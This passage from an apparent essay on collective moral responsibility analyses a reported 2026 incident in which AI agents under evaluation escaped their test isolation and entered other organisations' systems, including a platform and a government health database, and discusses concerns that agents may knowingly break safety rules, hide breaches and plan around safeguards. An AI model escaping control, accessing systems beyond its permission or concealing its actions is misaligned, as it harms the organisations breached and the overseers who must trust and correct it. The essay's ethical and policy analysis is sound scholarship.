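Afterwards, the company had a duty to stop the agents, tell the victim, preserve the records, let outsiders examine them and pay for the damage. Like any company that has lost control of a test, it also had a duty to search for other organisations its agents had entered, and to tell them before they found out for themselves. On the day of the Security Council's briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

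Employees' duties depended on what they could have known. An engineer who knew that the isolation was weak should have reported it, while a colleague who wrote documentation for another product had no reason to know about it. After the breach, everyone who had worked on the test owed investigators a full account, even if it embarrassed their managers.

The other five companies had not signed anything in July, so they could not have broken the accord. They could still have proposed common rules for isolating tests, since they knew what kind of systems the industry was building. Their position is different now that the accord requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is close to a description of the incident. A signatory whose agents do something similar in 2027 will have had the July incident as a warning and will have promised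 in writing to prevent it. The accord refers to training and deployment, but the agents in July were under evaluation, so the companies should state plainly that it also covers tests.

The American government could have required outside checks or prompt incident reports before July, because OpenAI is subject to its laws. Other governments could not have inspected the company, but they could protect their own databases. The United States has since arranged the accord, which postpones the decision on legislation. That delay could be very long, so the government should set a date for judging whether the voluntary steps have worked and say what result would lead it to legislate.

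The UN's bodies could have done very little to prevent the breach. The panel had published its first report only that month and had no authority over OpenAI's tests. The Dialogue met for only two days. They have had more to do since, because the panel found that a local failure of AI agents could spread across national boundaries. In its brief, the panel suggests adapting methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. At the May 2027 Dialogue, governments could each promise to share what their own companies tell them about incidents, without waiting for a treaty.

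### When some members of the group are AI agents

The July incident also raises the question of whether the AI agents themselves were responsible. The panel is concerned that companies' current training methods can give agents goals that nobody chose, and that such agents may knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done. A person could be blamed for doing this, but List requires a responsible agent to be able to judge right and wrong and to respond to that judgment. Knowingly breaking a rule doesn't show that an agent has this ability, and neither does hiding the breach, since animals also avoid detection.

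Even if the agents did deserve some blame, OpenAI would not deserve less, for the same reason that adding an eleventh person to the lever doesn't make the other ten less guilty of murder. The agents also have no money to compensate anybody.

Alternatively, the AI agents may have been part of the company. Collins's three conditions for a group agent do not require its members to have human bodies. An AI agent that writes code to a company's instructions, and whose reports influence managers' decisions, might meet all three if "commitment" to the group's decisions requires only a reliable disposition to comply. Someone who thinks commitment requires consciousness would instead call the agent a tool.

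The agents were not carrying out a decision of OpenAI's when they attacked the platform, just as a teacher who burgles a house on the way home is not acting for the school. The charge against OpenAI is therefore that it negligently let them do it, and that charge is the same whether one sees the agents as badly supervised members or as badly secured equipment. Liability needn't depend on the difference either, because an employer often has to pay for damage done by an employee who ignored instructions.

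Membership will matter more if AI agents take over much of a company's deliberation. Suppose a company replaces the 50 people who review its safety decisions with AI agents that consider only cost and speed. On Collins's account, the company might then stop being a moral agent, but it should not be able to escape blame by automating these reviews. The directors who made the change would be to blame for it, just as states are to blame when they give an organisation a mandate that excludes moral objections. To avoid losing its moral agency, a company could keep human reviewers with the authority to stop a decision and enough time to understand it.

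AI systems may also cause harms that no individual foresaw or controlled, and that nobody could have prevented with reasonable care. Some writers hope to fill this gap in responsibility by blaming the group that built or used the system. The philosopher Isaac Taylor doubts, with good reason, that collective responsibility can fill it. If a hundred engineers each lack the means to predict what a system will do, their organisation may still be able to predict it, for instance when each of them holds a piece of the evidence. But if the evidence doesn't exist, the organisation can't predict it either, and has the same excuse as its members.

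The doubt is weak in the July case, because the panel's immediate lesson was that basic precautions were missing, and an organisation can be blamed for that in the ordinary way. It is stronger for the panel's more serious concern, that future agents may understand the safeguards and plan around them. A company could then take every known precaution and still lose control. Even if it was not to blame for how it ran the test, it might be to blame for building a system that it had reason to think no precaution could contain. Each incident also makes surprise a weaker excuse. A company could not credibly claim in 2027 that nobody could have expected agents to break out of a test, because agents had already done so in 2026.

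### Which verdicts depend on the theory

Whether the UN panel is an agent depends on the theory of group agency. On Collins's account it is one, and people can criticise it as a body. On Erskine's account its agency is doubtful, particularly if it can act only by consensus. Narveson would judge each of its 40 scientists and other experts on their own contribution. The choice of theory affects who must answer for an old mistake. If the panel is an agent, members appointed in 2030 should correct a false reassurance from 2026 because it was the panel's own. If it isn't, they may still have good reason to correct it, but they would be correcting other people's work.

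The accord is at most a plural subject, and only on an account like Gilbert's. If it is one, a company that breaks its word wrongs the other signatories as well as the public. Wringe could say that humanity has an obligation to create the missing inspectorate, whereas Collins would assign duties only to the states and people who could take steps towards it. On either view, a foreign minister should do much the same thing.

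OpenAI is the easiest case, because a large company has a decision procedure, managers who can raise moral objections, and money. French, Erskine, List and Collins could all blame the company itself for poor isolation. Narveson would insist on identifying the responsible managers and engineers, and might conclude that their faults add up to less than the harm. If one extends Fleming's functional theory from states to companies, OpenAI could owe Hugging Face compensation whether or not the company is a moral agent.

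Other verdicts are the same on all these theories. The people who ran the July test, or the company they ran it for, should have isolated it better. Each signatory of the accord should have an auditor by 31 December, and if one doesn't, someone who doubts that groups can be morally responsible can still blame the executive who signed. Nobody can sensibly blame the Global Dialogue. A government that rejects an international inspectorate has a duty to explain what it is doing instead, whether that duty belongs to the state or to the officials who run it.
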